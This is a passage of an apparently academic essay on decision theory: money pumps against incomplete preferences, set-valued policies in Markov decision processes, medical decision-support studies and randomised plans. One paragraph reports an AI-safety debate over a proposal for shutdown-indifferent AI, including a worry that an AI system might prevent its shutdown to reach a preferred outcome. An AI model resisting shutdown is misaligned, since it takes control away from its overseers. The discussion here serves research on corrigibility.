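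Yet obedience rewards, which penalise any act the plan rules out, fit every hyperplan on a finite process, including Nell's. They can do so because each menu is a separate state, which lets them value the same course differently depending on what else was available. Taking A− brings 0 from {A−, B} but −1 from {A, A−, B}, so A− has no single value and step 3 of the proof fails.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. In his view, a rational person doesn't care for its own sake about what she could have had, so "A− when A was available" is the same outcome as plain A−. One therefore can't, on his view, ensure that each outcome has one value by counting the two as different.

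The proof also assumes that the plan permits only the options with the highest value. A planner who permits everything close enough to the best can produce the same pattern with one value per outcome. For example, let A be worth 10, B 9.5 and A− 9, and let the plan permit anything within 0.6 of the best available option. It permits both options in {A, B} and both in {A−, B}, but it rules out A− when all three are available, because A− is worth 1 less than A.

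Adding a fee to the law course rules out this explanation. Let B− be the law course with an extra £100 fee. Suppose the plan permits only A from {A, A−} and only B from {B, B−}, but permits both options from {A, B−} and from {B, A−}. If the planner uses a margin *m*, the first two menus require *v*(A) − *v*(A−) and *v*(B) − *v*(B−) each to exceed *m*, so their sum exceeds 2*m*. The other two menus require *v*(A) − *v*(B−) and *v*(B) − *v*(A−) each to be at most *m*, so their sum is at most 2*m*. But both sums equal *v*(A) + *v*(B) − *v*(A−) − *v*(B−), which cannot both exceed 2*m* and be at most 2*m*.

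### Maximal and optimal options

The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes between optimal and maximal options. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every available alternative, and maximal if no available alternative is better. Both of Ida's rides are optimal and maximal. Nell's two courses are maximal, but neither is optimal, because neither is at least as good as the other. If Nell permitted only optimal options, she would permit nothing from {A, B}, so she wouldn't have a hyperplan.

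Permitting only the maximal options always leaves Nell at least one permitted option if the menu is finite and "better than" has no cycles. She can start with any option and keep moving to a better one. She can't return to an option she has left, so she eventually reaches one that no other option is better than. Gustafsson gives an example with a cycle. A coffee drinker likes sweetness but prefers less sugar when she can't taste the difference. She can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, so she prefers one to two and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one and three, so she prefers three to one. Every cup is worse than another, so none is maximal and none is permitted.

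*A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015) proposes a stricter rule, Strong Maximality, which also rules out any option exactly as good as one it has already eliminated. Suppose Nell considers a teaching course exactly as good as A−, but can't compare it with A. The teaching course is maximal, since nothing available is better. But A− is worse than A, so Strong Maximality eliminates A−, and therefore the teaching course too. The two rules differ here only because Nell's preferences aren't transitive. If they were, A would be better than the teaching course.

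Gustafsson would not call either of Nell's courses permissible. He thinks that choosing either of two incomparable options is neither irrational nor rationally permitted. Gibbard's definition excludes this third status, because a hyperplan permits whatever it doesn't rule out.

Gambles need a further rule. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin to decide which of two envelopes gets a place on the clarinet course and which gets a place on the law course, then adds £100 to the left envelope. Each envelope offers an even chance of either course, and the left one has an extra £100 whichever course it contains. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that one should prefer the left envelope in cases of this kind. Yet comparing the envelopes' contents after each possible toss would suggest that both are okay, since £100 doesn't settle the choice between careers. If the paper is right,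 Nell can't decide which gambles to permit just by comparing what they would give her in each possible case.

### The money pump

Nell holds her place on the clarinet course, A. A dealer offers to swap it for B, and then offers her A− for B. Each swap is okay if she considers it on its own, but if she accepts both, she ends up back on the clarinet course with £100 less. This can't happen with a tie, because if A and B were equally good, her plan would rule out the second swap.

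A money pump like this one doesn't force Nell to lose anything. Gustafsson points out that she may stop at B, in which case the dealer has only exchanged one course for another. But a plan that allows both swaps lets her pay for something she could have kept for free. The driver who mustn't mix left and right had the same problem.

#### Refusing the first swap

Gustafsson thinks the mistake is the first swap. It can lead to B, which is no better than A, or to A−, which is worse, so a cautious Nell keeps A. She therefore gives up the law course, which she considers no worse than A, just because the dealer will make another offer afterwards. She has to refuse the swap even if she is certain she would turn down A−, because Gustafsson's argument for caution doesn't depend on what she expects to pick.

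Caution doesn't always protect her either. Gustafsson constructs another money pump, with four offers, against people who are cautious in this way. Nell again starts with A and knows all the offers in advance.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | clarinet with a £100 fee | offer 2 |
| 2 | clarinet with a £200 fee | offer 3 |
| 3 | law with no fee | offer 4 |
| 4 | law with a £100 fee | clarinet with no fee |

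She works backwards. At offer 4, the options are incomparable, so both are okay. At offer 3, declining might lead to law with a fee, which is worse than law without one, and can't lead to anything better, so she would accept. At offer 2, she therefore chooses between clarinet for £200 and law, and both are okay. At offer 1, declining might lead to clarinet for £200, which is worse than clarinet for £100, and can't lead to anything better. So she accepts the first offer and pays £100, although she could have kept the course for nothing by declining every time. Unlike in the two-swap pump, she has no permitted way to avoid the loss.

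Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences are complete, so that of any two options, either one is better or they are exactly equally good. If he is right, a rational hyperplan permits two options only when they tie. Nell could then permit both A and B only if a fee of £100, or even a penny, for the clarinet course would make her choose the law course instead. Anyone convinced by the small-improvement argument will find that hard to accept. *There are no coherence theorems* objects that money-pump conclusions aren't theorems, because they need substantive assumptions, and that one assumption behind the argument for completeness is probably false.

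#### Remembering what one has turned down

One such assumption, which Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, is that what is okay at a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. Nell can reject it and adopt a rule against taking anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up A, the rule forbids A−, so the two-swap pump stops working.

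The rule also blocks the pump with four offers. At offer 4, Nell has already turned down law without a fee, so she can't take law with a fee, and she keeps the clarinet course. At offer 3 she may therefore take law or decline and keep the clarinet course, with no fee either way. At offer 2 she declines, because she has already turned down a lower fee. At offer 1 she foresees that declining leads to clarinet or law with no fee, so she declines there too.

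A hyperplan can include this rule, just as it could include the driver's earlier turn. But Nell then needs at least two entries for the menu {A−, B}, one for when she has given up A and one for when she never had it. Like the driver, she has to remember which applies. If her preferences are transitive, though, she can forget any option she turned down that is worse than another she turned down.

*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* recommends a similar strategy even for people whose preferences are cyclic. They should look at the whole sequence of choices, pick an ending in which nobody has money-pumped them, and stick to that plan. To do so, they may have to take an option they like less than another one available at the time. Nell can follow her plan without doing this, because B is no worse than A−.

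Philosophers call this kind of planning resolute choice. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions and rejects them all as replies to money pumps. If people stick to a plan by changing their preferences, for example, he thinks they concede that their original preferences were irrational. If they make themselves unable to deviate, they have used an option that wasn't in the original problem. The mildest version, which suits Nell, is to follow a plan as long as one doesn't prefer to abandon it. Gustafsson asks what would be irrational about taking A− once A is gone. Giving up A is by then a sunk cost, and Nell doesn't prefer B to A−.

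This is a good objection to a hyperplan that forbids A− at that point, because Nell needs some reason to forbid it. But she has to pick between B and A−, and she can use a tie-breaking rule that relies on her memory. Such a rule needs no more justification than choosing by the order of a list. Gustafsson himself says that the mild version conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability only if one makes that version a requirement of rationality. The drawback is that Nell's hyperplan still permits both swaps, so only her policy prevents her from losing money.

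Here are the verdicts under each approach. The last column is for a Nell who never had A.

| How Nell plans | A or B, with A− to follow | B or A−, after giving up A | B or A−, never having had A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each choice on its own | both okay | both okay | both okay |
| Caution | only A | both okay | both okay |
| Memory in the hyperplan | both okay | only B | both okay |
| Memory as a tie-breaking rule | both okay | both okay, picks B | both okay |
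| A and B tie | both okay | only B | only B |

During the dealer's two offers, a Nell whose hyperplan includes memory looks the same as one who thinks the courses tie. They differ only in the last column.

#### Does the agent end up with a complete ranking?

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) develops memory into a general rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the agent considers the plans that are still available and acceptable, and picks any of them that wasn't worse than another plan at an earlier point. Petersen proves that if the agent knows the whole sequence of choices and no chance is involved, the rule leads only to endings that Bradley's Strong Maximality permits in a single choice among all the endings. For Nell, choosing from {A, A−, B}, these are A and B. Petersen extends the result to choices that involve chance, and shows that looking ahead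 without the memory condition doesn't always prevent a loss.

Petersen defended a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for an AI system that doesn't resist being shut down. The proposal requires the system to have no preference between certain outcomes that differ in when it shuts down. In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that an agent following Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had a complete ranking. He didn't think it mattered for shutdown whether the agent's act was required or just the one it happened to pick.

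Petersen replied by comparing menus. Let A+ be slightly better than A, and B+ slightly better than B. An agent that picks B from {A, A+, B} needn't prefer B to A+, since it might pick A+ next time. It isn't indifferent between them either, because then it would always pick B+ from {A+, B, B+}, but it might also pick A+.

Petersen is right about the hyperplan, but Wentworth is concerned with the policy. If Nell follows a tie-breaking rule that always favours law, she takes B from both {A, B} and {A−, B}, which fits a complete ranking of B first, then A, then A−. Someone who saw only her picks couldn't tell that she considers the courses incomparable. If she instead takes B from {A, B} but A− from {A−, B}, no ranking fits, because she also prefers A to A−. Those picks lose her £100 in the two-swap pump. So a tie-breaking rule that protects her from the pump may also hide that she can't rank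 the courses.

Another commenter reversed the pump. Suppose that Nell can swap A for B and then B for A+. Keeping A is now a mistake because she could have A+, so she has to accept B even though it is no better than A. The commenter worried that an AI system might likewise go through a shutdown, or prevent one, to reach an outcome it prefers. Petersen answered that the rule still permits stopping at B, so it doesn't require the agent to favour A+ over B, and that Thornley's proposal imposes further conditions. But the rule still requires the first swap. To plan her response to the dealer's first offer, Nell therefore needs to know which offers will follow, as well as how A compares with B.

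## Following sets of okay acts over many steps

Because Nell couldn't rank the courses, her plan permitted two swaps that together cost her £100. Okay steps can also add up to a bad result even when every option has an exact value. Whether they do depends on how the planner chose the okay options and how long the process can go on.

### When okay steps always work

Suppose a model has finitely many states and actions, γ is below 1, and the hyperplan permits only the actions with the highest Q∗ in each state. Then every policy that complies with the hyperplan is optimal in every state, however it breaks ties.

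1. Since π takes a best option in *s*, V∗(*s*) is the expected reward for that option plus γ times the expected V∗ of the next state.
2. V_π(*s*) is the same expected reward plus γ times the expected V_π of the next state.
3. Subtracting one from the other, the gap between V∗(*s*) and V_π(*s*) is γ times the expected gap at the next state.
4. Let *D* be the largest gap in any state. An expected gap can't exceed *D*, so *D* ≤ γ × *D*. Since γ is below 1 and *D* isn't negative, *D* is 0.

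The agent can even break a tie differently each time she returns to a state. Discounting multiplies her possible loss after *n* optimal steps by γⁿ, so it shrinks towards 0 as *n* grows.

If the process must end within a fixed number of steps, the result also holds without discounting, because we can work backwards from the end. That is why all four compliant policies on the traveller's journey earn 10.

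### Waiting forever

In a process with a single state, no discounting and no fixed end, suppose the agent can either act, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the process, or wait, which gives 0 and leaves her in the same state. Then Q∗(act) = 1, and Q∗(wait) = 0 + 1 = 1 too, since she can still act next time. A plan that permits every option with the highest Q∗ therefore permits both. If she always waits, she complies with the plan at every step but gets no reward.

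The proof fails at its last step, because *D* ≤ *D* is true of any number. Waiting is worth 1 only if she acts later, and the plan never requires her to.

With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth only 0.9, so the plan rules it out. A deadline also works. If the tenth day is her last chance, waiting on that day is worth 0, so the plan requires her to act by then, and every compliant policy earns 1. But both remedies change the problem. Discounting lowers the payoff with each day of delay, and the deadline rules out acting on the eleventh day, which would have been just as good.

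In the original problem, the acceptable policies are those under which she eventually acts. No hyperplan permits exactly these policies, even if its circumstances include how long she has waited. A hyperplan that permits waiting every day also permits never acting, while one that rules out waiting on a particular day excludes every policy under which she acts later, although those policies also earn 1.

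### Goals of avoiding and goals of achieving

Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002) show how general this problem is in *Permissive strategies*, which covers games between a controller, such as a program that runs a machine, and its environment on a finite graph of positions. A strategy gives the controller a set of permitted moves after each history of play. The strategy is winning if the controller wins whichever permitted moves it makes and whatever the environment does. One strategy is more permissive than another if it allows every course of play that the other allows, plus at least one more. Permissive strategies are useful to engineers because a controller with several permitted moves can use another one when a fault temporarily blocks its first choice.

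In a safety game, the controller wins if it never enters a bad position. Such a game always has a most permissive winning strategy, which one can find as follows:

1. Start with the set of all positions that aren't bad.
2. Remove a position if it is the controller's turn there and every move leads out of the set, or if it is the environment's turn and at least one move does.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.
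4. Permit every move that stays in the set.

The controller wins because play never leaves the set. No winning strategy can permit more moves, because from any position outside the set the environment can force play into a bad position.

Bernet and colleagues also prove a converse, that any game with a most permissive winning strategy is essentially a safety game. Suppose an endless play never leaves the positions from which the controller can still win. For any number of steps, some winning strategy allows the controller to follow that play for that long and then turn to winning. A most permissive strategy must allow all of these beginnings, so it allows the whole endless play. Every such play must therefore be a win, so the controller only has to stay in the winning positions.

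In the waiting problem, waiting forever loses. A strategy can permit any finite number of days of waiting, but another strategy always permits one more. A plan never to lie, by contrast, needs only a verdict against lying on each occasion. A plan to visit Rome someday can't consist of such verdicts unless it includes a deadline, because staying home on any one day doesn't break it.

For goals that involve more than safety, Bernet and colleagues look for a strategy that allows everything allowed by any memoryless winning strategy (one whose permitted moves depend only on the present position). They turn the game into a safety game by counting visits to unfavourable positions and treating a count above a set limit as a loss. In the waiting problem, this limit is a deadline. In *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*, Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011) instead score each strategy by the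 average number or weight of the moves it blocks, so two strategies can be compared even if each allows something the other doesn't.

### Small losses that add up

Even with discounting, small losses can add up for a planner who permits options slightly worse than the best. Suppose a worker earns 1 on each day she is careful and 0.9 on each day she is careless. The job never ends, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Being careful every day is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. One careless day followed by careful ones is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.9, which is 1 per cent less. A planner who permits anything within 0.1 of the best therefore permits carelessness every day. But if the worker is always careless, she earns only 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, a loss of 10 per cent.

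Tang and colleagues prove that if every permitted option has a Q∗ value within ε of the best, then no compliant policy loses more than ε/(1 − γ). The proof is the same as before, except that the gap in each state can now grow by ε, so *D* ≤ ε + γ × *D*. At a discount factor of 0.99, losses of 0.1 a step could total 10.

The planner could ensure that the worker never loses more than 0.1 in total by permitting only options within 0.01 of the best. But that would rule out even a single careless day, which would lose her only 0.1. The problem arises because Q∗ measures an option's value if the worker makes no mistakes afterwards, while the plan permits her to keep making them.

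### Judging a set by its worst use

Milani Fard and Pineau (2011), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, deal with this by assuming the worst about later choices. They wanted to build systems that advise people, especially doctors, who they thought would be slow to accept a program that gave them no choice of treatment. Their set-valued policies leave the final choice to the user, which makes them the closest working counterpart of hyperplans.

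The worst-case value of an action under a set-valued policy Π is

Q_Π(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × ( *r*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γ × min Q_Π(*s′*, *a′*) )

This is the Bellman optimality equation with the maximum replaced by a minimum over the actions that Π permits in *s′*. The worst-case value of a state is the value of its worst permitted action. Ordinary planning software can compute these values if one removes the actions that Π rules out, reverses the sign of every reward, solves for the best policy and reverses the sign of the answer. For the worker who may be careful or careless, the worst-case value is 9.

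Milani Fard and Pineau then choose a tolerance ε and require the worst-case value of every state to be at least (1 − ε)V∗. Within that limit, they want to permit as many actions as possible. Adding an action can't raise the worst-case value of any state, so it can't repair a set-valued policy that is already below the limit. A planner who keeps adding actions eventually reaches a set-valued policy that she can't add to without breaking the limit.

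The planner may reach different set-valued policies that she can't extend, depending on where she starts. Take the driver who can afford only one toll. Suppose the free road is worth 1 and the toll road 0 at the first junction, the free road is worth 9 and the toll road 8 at the second, and ε is 0.15. The best total is 10, so the worst case from the start must be at least 8.5. Permitting the toll road at just one junction, whichever it is, leaves a worst case of 9, but permitting it at both lowers the worst case to 8. The planner therefore has two set-valued policies that she can't extend or merge without falling below 8.5.

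#### Two algorithms for the largest set-valued policy

Among such policies, Milani Fard and Pineau look for the one that permits the most actions, summed over all states. They give two ways to find it.

One method uses a mixed-integer program, which is a list of linear constraints on unknowns, some of which must be whole numbers. It has one unknown for the worst-case value of each state and one for each state-action pair, which is 1 if the policy permits the action in that state and 0 if it doesn't. The constraints require that each state has at least one permitted action, that no state's value is below the limit, and that a state's value is no higher than that of any action permitted there. A standard solver then looks for the solution that permits the most state-action pairs.

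The other is a search that starts from a cautious set-valued policy. The policy permits an action only if it would be good enough even if everything after it were worth only 1 − ε times the best possible value. The search then adds actions one at a time and abandons a branch as soon as a worst-case value falls below the limit.

The driver example contradicts Milani Fard and Pineau's claim that any set-valued policy that can't be extended includes the cautious one. The cautious policy permits the toll road only at the second junction, where no choices follow. The planner can instead permit the toll road only at the first junction. This policy can't be extended, yet it doesn't include the cautious one. The search can therefore miss the largest policy. If the first junction had three toll roads, each with a payoff of 0, the largest policy would permit all four roads there and only the free road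 at the second junction, for a total of five actions. The search would begin with the cautious policy's three actions and be unable to add any. The integer program doesn't have this flaw.

Both methods take exponential time in the worst case, but the search is practical for larger problems. Milani Fard and Pineau applied it to data from a trial of treatments for depression with more than 4,000 patients. Each state combined one of up to four treatment stages with one of four ranges of a depression score. There were 19 treatments, and the reward was 1 for remission. With 304 state-action pairs, the integer program was impractical, but the search took 1.4 seconds with no tolerance and about two minutes at a tolerance of 0.02. For the least depressed patients at the second stage, its solution permitted one treatment at a tolerance of 0.01, two at 0.015 and four at 0.02.

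#### Hints in a web-navigation game

Because experiments with doctors are expensive, Milani Fard and Pineau tested the idea with a game. Players got a target word and tried to reach as many pages containing it as they could in a schools edition of Wikipedia. They moved by clicking a word on the current page. The game then searched for that word together with a keyword from the page, and sent the player to one of the top eight results at random. Each player had ten attempts.

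The researchers modeled the game by sorting the pages into 20 topics, used as states, and taking 20 sets of keywords as actions. They estimated the transitions and rewards from 200,000 random moves. They compared a computer that picked keywords from the best action, people who played unaided, and people who saw words highlighted from a set-valued policy with a tolerance of 0.1. The players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Only four of the seven target words drew enough players to report results.

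| Target word | Computer, hits | People alone, hits (players) | People with hints, hits (players) | p-value, hints against no hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 1.88 | 1.94 (86) | 2.63 (86) | 0.012 |
| Military | 4.72 | 4.86 (67) | 5.61 (97) | 0.049 |
| Book | 3.77 | 3.67 (98) | 4.39 (83) | 0.014 |
| Animal | 2.50 | 3.18 (92) | 3.42 (123) | 0.46 |

People with hints did better on average than both the computer and the people who played alone. For "animal", where the model was poor, the hints made little difference. But only the result for "marriage" remains significant after a standard correction for running four tests, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. Also, no group saw highlighted words from only the single best action, so the experiment can't show whether a set of actions helps more than one good suggestion.

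### Learning the sets from experience

The methods of Milani Fard and Pineau need a model with known transition probabilities. Tang and colleagues designed a rule for learning a set-valued policy from experience instead. They permit an action if its *worst-case* value is at least 1 − ζ times V∗, where ζ is the tolerance. The rule is "near-greedy", because a greedy rule would permit only the best action. The learner first estimates V∗ with an ordinary learning algorithm and sets its worst-case estimates to 0. It then repeats these steps:

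1. Take an action *a* in state *s*, and observe the reward *r* and the next state *s′*.
2. List the actions in *s′* whose current estimates are at least (1 − ζ) × V∗(*s′*).
3. If the list isn't empty, take the lowest estimate on it. If it is empty, take the highest estimate of any action in *s′*.
4. Multiply that number by γ and add *r*.
5. Move the estimate for *a* in *s* part of the way towards the result.

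If no state can occur twice and no reward is negative, exactly one set-valued policy satisfies the near-greedy rule, and the learner's estimates converge to that policy's values under the usual conditions. One can construct the policy by working backwards from the last choices, so the tolerance goes to later choices first. In the driver's case, the rule permits the toll road at the second junction and must therefore exclude it at the first.

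If states can recur, there may be no such policy. The waiting problem with a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.2 is an example. If the plan rules out waiting, waiting once is worth 0.9, above the threshold of 0.8, so the plan should permit it. But if the plan permits waiting, in the worst case the agent waits forever and gets 0, so the plan should rule it out. Tang and colleagues give a similar example with two states.

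On small artificial problems, the near-greedy rule worked roughly as hoped. In a chain of states with no loops, it permitted nearly as many actions as the integer program, averaging 2 per state at a tolerance of 0.03, compared with the integer program's 2.25. In an 8-by-8 grid, it kept its worst case within small tolerances, whereas permitting every action with a high enough Q∗ often exceeded them. At tolerances of 0.9 and above, that simpler method had a worst case below 10 per cent of the optimum. But when the chain included backward moves, the near-greedy rule did not converge at a tolerance of 0.2.

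They also applied the method to hospital records of 20,940 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They grouped the patients' conditions into 750 states. An action was one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and the reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death. At a tolerance of 0.05, half the states had more than one permitted action. Two statistical methods estimated the value of choosing from these sets at 84.3 and 89.7, compared with 91.6 and 92.2 for the estimated best policy. The actual patients' average reward was 73.1.

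These figures don't show that the sets would have saved lives. Tang and colleagues warn that such estimates from past records are unreliable, and the guarantee doesn't apply where rewards are negative. The learned sets also sometimes grouped very high doses of both fluid and vasopressors with no treatment as nearly equivalent choices, which is hard to use as advice. The researchers suggest that some patients are so ill that either choice leads to a similar outcome, but even then a doctor could hardly consider them interchangeable.

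### Newer tests and a different kind of set

More recent work has tested action sets on people and questioned whether the worst case is the right way to judge them. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment than the web-navigation game, in which 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game about fighting a forest fire on a 10-by-10 grid. At each step, the player put out the fire in one burning square, and the reward was minus the number of squares that caught fire. An AI agent scored the burning squares from 0 to 1, and the system greyed out those whose scores were too far below the best. Players couldn't click a greyed-out square, so these sets were binding, unlike the highlighted words.

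At the best tolerance, supported players earned 29.65 per cent more reward than unsupported ones and 2.31 per cent more than the AI agent. The gain over the agent is more striking because the agent played far better than people did on their own. But the researchers picked the best tolerance from the same games in which they measured the gains, so their figures may exaggerate them. They also note that they tested only one simple game.

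They choose the tolerance that gives the highest average reward with real players, but don't guarantee a worst case. The system adds a small random bonus to every score except the best, so that average reward changes gradually with the tolerance. An algorithm can then try tolerances across the whole range and concentrate on the most promising intervals.

*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) applies similar reasoning to chess advice. The best move under perfect play may lead to a position the player can't handle, so an adviser should value each move by how that player is likely to continue. If the traveller goes right at B half the time, an adviser should value the train at 9, rather than its Q∗ of 10 or its worst case of 8, and recommend the bus.

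Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026) value a set of treatments for a single decision by modelling how a doctor will choose from it (*Set-Valued Policy Learning*). Suppose a set contains one treatment with a 90 per cent chance of success and another with an 80 per cent chance. The set's value is 80 in the worst case and 85 if doctors choose at random. If past doctors chose the better treatment three times as often as the other, the value is 87.5. A worst-case analysis ignores the doctor's skill, but this method relies on future doctors choosing as past ones did.

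One of their methods also uses sets to allow for uncertainty about which treatment is best. It estimates a range for each treatment's average outcome and keeps every treatment whose upper end is at least as high as the highest lower end. If the ranges are 80 to 90, 75 to 85 and 60 to 70, the highest lower end is 80, so the method keeps the first two treatments. When the ranges are reliable, the set includes at least one best treatment with a probability the designer can choose in advance, such as 95 per cent. Milani Fard and Pineau had mentioned this use of sets but left it for future work.

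A set of this kind contains the treatments that the data haven't ruled out, so it resembles Una's uncertainty about the bus and the train more than Ida's judgment that both are okay. More data could narrow the ranges until only one treatment remained. But if a tolerance permits a treatment because it really is almost as good as the best, more data can't remove it.

### What depends on the tolerance

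These set-valued policies share a hyperplan's form, but the acts they permit depend on a tolerance that the designer chose. In the depression model, the system may rule out a treatment at a tolerance of 0.01 and permit it at 0.02 for the same patient. Milani Fard and Pineau suggest showing doctors the sets for several tolerances, so that they can use a larger set when they want to rely more on their own judgment. A hyperplan would have to specify which set applies. The remission data can't determine how much chance of remission a patient may give up to avoid side effects, which is itself a question about what is okay.

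A tolerance chosen to improve people's scores is even less a judgment about which acts are okay. The firefighting system may grey out a square that a careful player could safely choose, because players do better on average with fewer choices.

A doctor's own hyperplan may also rule out some permitted treatments because of side effects not counted in the reward. With a worst-case guarantee, she can safely remove these treatments as long as she leaves at least one permitted treatment in each state, because removing options can't lower the worst case. Adding a treatment that the system left out is riskier, since it can break the guarantee in earlier states as well as in the state where she adds it.

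## Plans that choose at random

Set-valued policies leave the final choice to a doctor, a player or a tie-breaking rule. A stochastic policy also specifies how to make that choice, by giving every action a probability. To compare such a policy with a hyperplan, we have to use these probabilities to classify each action as okay or not.

### Permitting whatever has a positive probability

The simplest translation permits an action if its probability is above 0. This gives the right result for Ida if she tosses a coin between the bus and the train, since it permits both rides and rules out walking.

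But many learning programs use softmax policies, which give better actions a higher probability without ever ruling out the worse ones. The probability of action *a* in state *s* is proportional to exp(Q(*s*, *a*)/τ), where τ is a positive number called the temperature. The lower the temperature, the more the policy favours the best actions. At Home, with action values of 10, 10 and 4 and a temperature of 1, the probability of walking is

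e⁴ / (e¹⁰ + e¹⁰ + e⁴) ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12 per cent. Each ride gets about 49.94 per cent. The translation therefore permits walking, although walking is worth 6 less than either ride. An exponential is never 0, so every softmax policy translates into the hyperplan that permits everything everywhere, whatever the values are.

Ignoring small probabilities doesn't solve the problem. A cutoff of 1 per cent rules out walking at a temperature of 1, but not at a temperature of 3, where walking has a probability of about 6 per cent. Even at a temperature of 1, the cutoff permits going right at B, which has a probability of 12 per cent. Another rule would permit only the most probable actions, which for a softmax policy are exactly those with the highest value. But a traveller at A who goes left three times out of four and right otherwise may think both turns are okay, and this rule would exclude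 going right. We can't tell from a policy's probabilities which actions are permissible unless we know why the policy has those probabilities.

A softmax policy also contains information that a hyperplan lacks. Each ride is about 403 times as likely as walking, and the natural logarithm of 403 is about 6. Anyone who knows that the temperature is 1 can therefore work out that the value of walking is about 6 less than that of each ride.

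### Counting each lottery as an option

The alternative is to treat every lottery over the acts as an option. The traveller at Home then has infinitely many options, one for each way of dividing the probability among the bus, the train and walking. If she maximises expected reward, her hyperplan permits all and only the lotteries that give walking zero probability. A stochastic policy corresponds to a hyperplan that permits exactly one lottery in each state. The softmax policy, for example, requires the lottery with a 0.12 per cent chance of walking, and a traveller who walks because of that lottery's outcome has complied with the policy.

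This translation loses no information, but it fits badly with Gibbard's requirement that options be maximally specific acts. "Toss a coin to choose between the train and the bus" doesn't specify which ride the traveller takes. One can reply that an option only has to be as specific as the agent can make it, and she can't choose how the coin will land. But once it has landed, she is in a new situation, because Gibbard's definition of a situation includes a time, and the hyperplan must cover that situation too. If the toss selects the train and the rides are equally good, she may still take the bus. If a softmax draw selects walking, a plan to maximise reward forbids her to walk. The lottery is a single option only if she can't reconsider between the draw and the act.

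The softmax hyperplan has two further drawbacks. It requires one particular mixture of taking the bus, taking the train and walking, so it rules out doing any of them for certain. An observer also cannot check compliance from a single trip, because the required lottery could produce any of these acts. The observer would need a long record to notice that the traveller was walking too often.

### When randomising makes no difference

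In a finite Markov decision process with a discount factor below 1, an agent who can see which state she is in never needs to randomise. Every policy that always takes an action with the highest Q∗ is optimal, so she can pick one such action in each state and keep to it. A lottery's value is the average of the values of its acts, and an average can't be higher than the best of them. Randomising between the bus and the train doesn't change her expected value. The softmax policy lowers it at Home by 0.0012 × 6, or about 0.007.

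A more general result doesn't require the agent to see the state. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) prove it in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* and credit it to John Isbell (1957). If a single agent in a finite problem never meets the same information set twice in one run, then for any plan that randomises, some plan that doesn't is at least as good. This is because, when the plan is held fixed everywhere except at one information set, the expected payoff is a weighted average of the expected payoffs from each act there. Moving all the probability to the best act therefore can't lower it. Repeating this for each information set removes all the randomness.

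The result doesn't cover opponents who respond to the agent's plan, or agents who may face the same information set twice without knowing it.

### Matching pennies

Pat and Max each show one side of a coin. Pat wins 1 from Max if the sides match, and Max wins 1 from Pat if they don't. If Max shows heads half the time, heads and tails are each worth 0 to Pat on average, so a plan that permits her best acts permits both.

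Pat can comply with that plan by showing heads in every round, but once Max notices, he shows tails and wins every time. A fixed tie-breaking rule, such as taking the first option on a list, would have this effect. If Pat shows heads with probability *h* and Max knows *h*, he shows whichever side she shows less often, and she loses |2*h* − 1| a round on average. This loss is 0.2 at *h* = 0.6 and is zero only at *h* = 0.5.

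The verdict that both sides are okay omits the probability of playing each one, which is what protects her. Treating lotteries as the options helps only if the plan also accounts for how Max will respond. If he is certain to keep playing an even mixture, every lottery is worth 0 and all of them are okay, but if he can learn which lottery she uses, only the even one is okay.

Something similar can happen without an opponent. Harper's *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice* (2022), in the same volume as Yalcin's chapter, discusses a case due to Andy Egan. Someone is thinking of shooting an enemy, but she may have a brain lesion that both inclines her to shoot and spoils her aim. As she leans more towards shooting, it becomes more likely that she has the lesion and will miss, so shooting looks worse. Her deliberation settles at a point where shooting and not shooting have the same expected utility.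 Harper reports a calculation by Sona Ghosh that selects a mixture of the two acts at this point, although the mixture has no higher expected utility than either act. A hyperplan based on those utilities alone would permit shooting, not shooting and the mixture.

### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, a man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a dangerous area, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. He can't tell the exits apart, and at an exit he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

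He can't plan to pass the first exit and take the second. If he plans always to exit, he gets 0, and if he plans always to continue, he gets 1. Suppose instead that he continues with probability *q* at each exit, using a fresh random draw each time. He gets home with probability *q*(1 − *q*) and reaches the motel with probability *q*², so the plan is worth

4*q*(1 − *q*) + *q*² = 4*q* − 3*q*²

This is highest at *q* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit gives him 1.25. A single toss at the bar would not help, because it would only decide whether he always exits or always continues. The earlier proof fails here because *q* applies twice on the same trip, so the formula contains *q*².

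A hyperplan for plain acts has to permit the same acts at both exits, because the driver can't tell the exits apart. It can permit only exiting, only continuing, or both. If it permits both, he complies if he follows the best policy, but also if he always exits, which gets him nothing. To single out the best policy, the plan has to specify the probability of exiting.

### Whether the driver should keep to his plan

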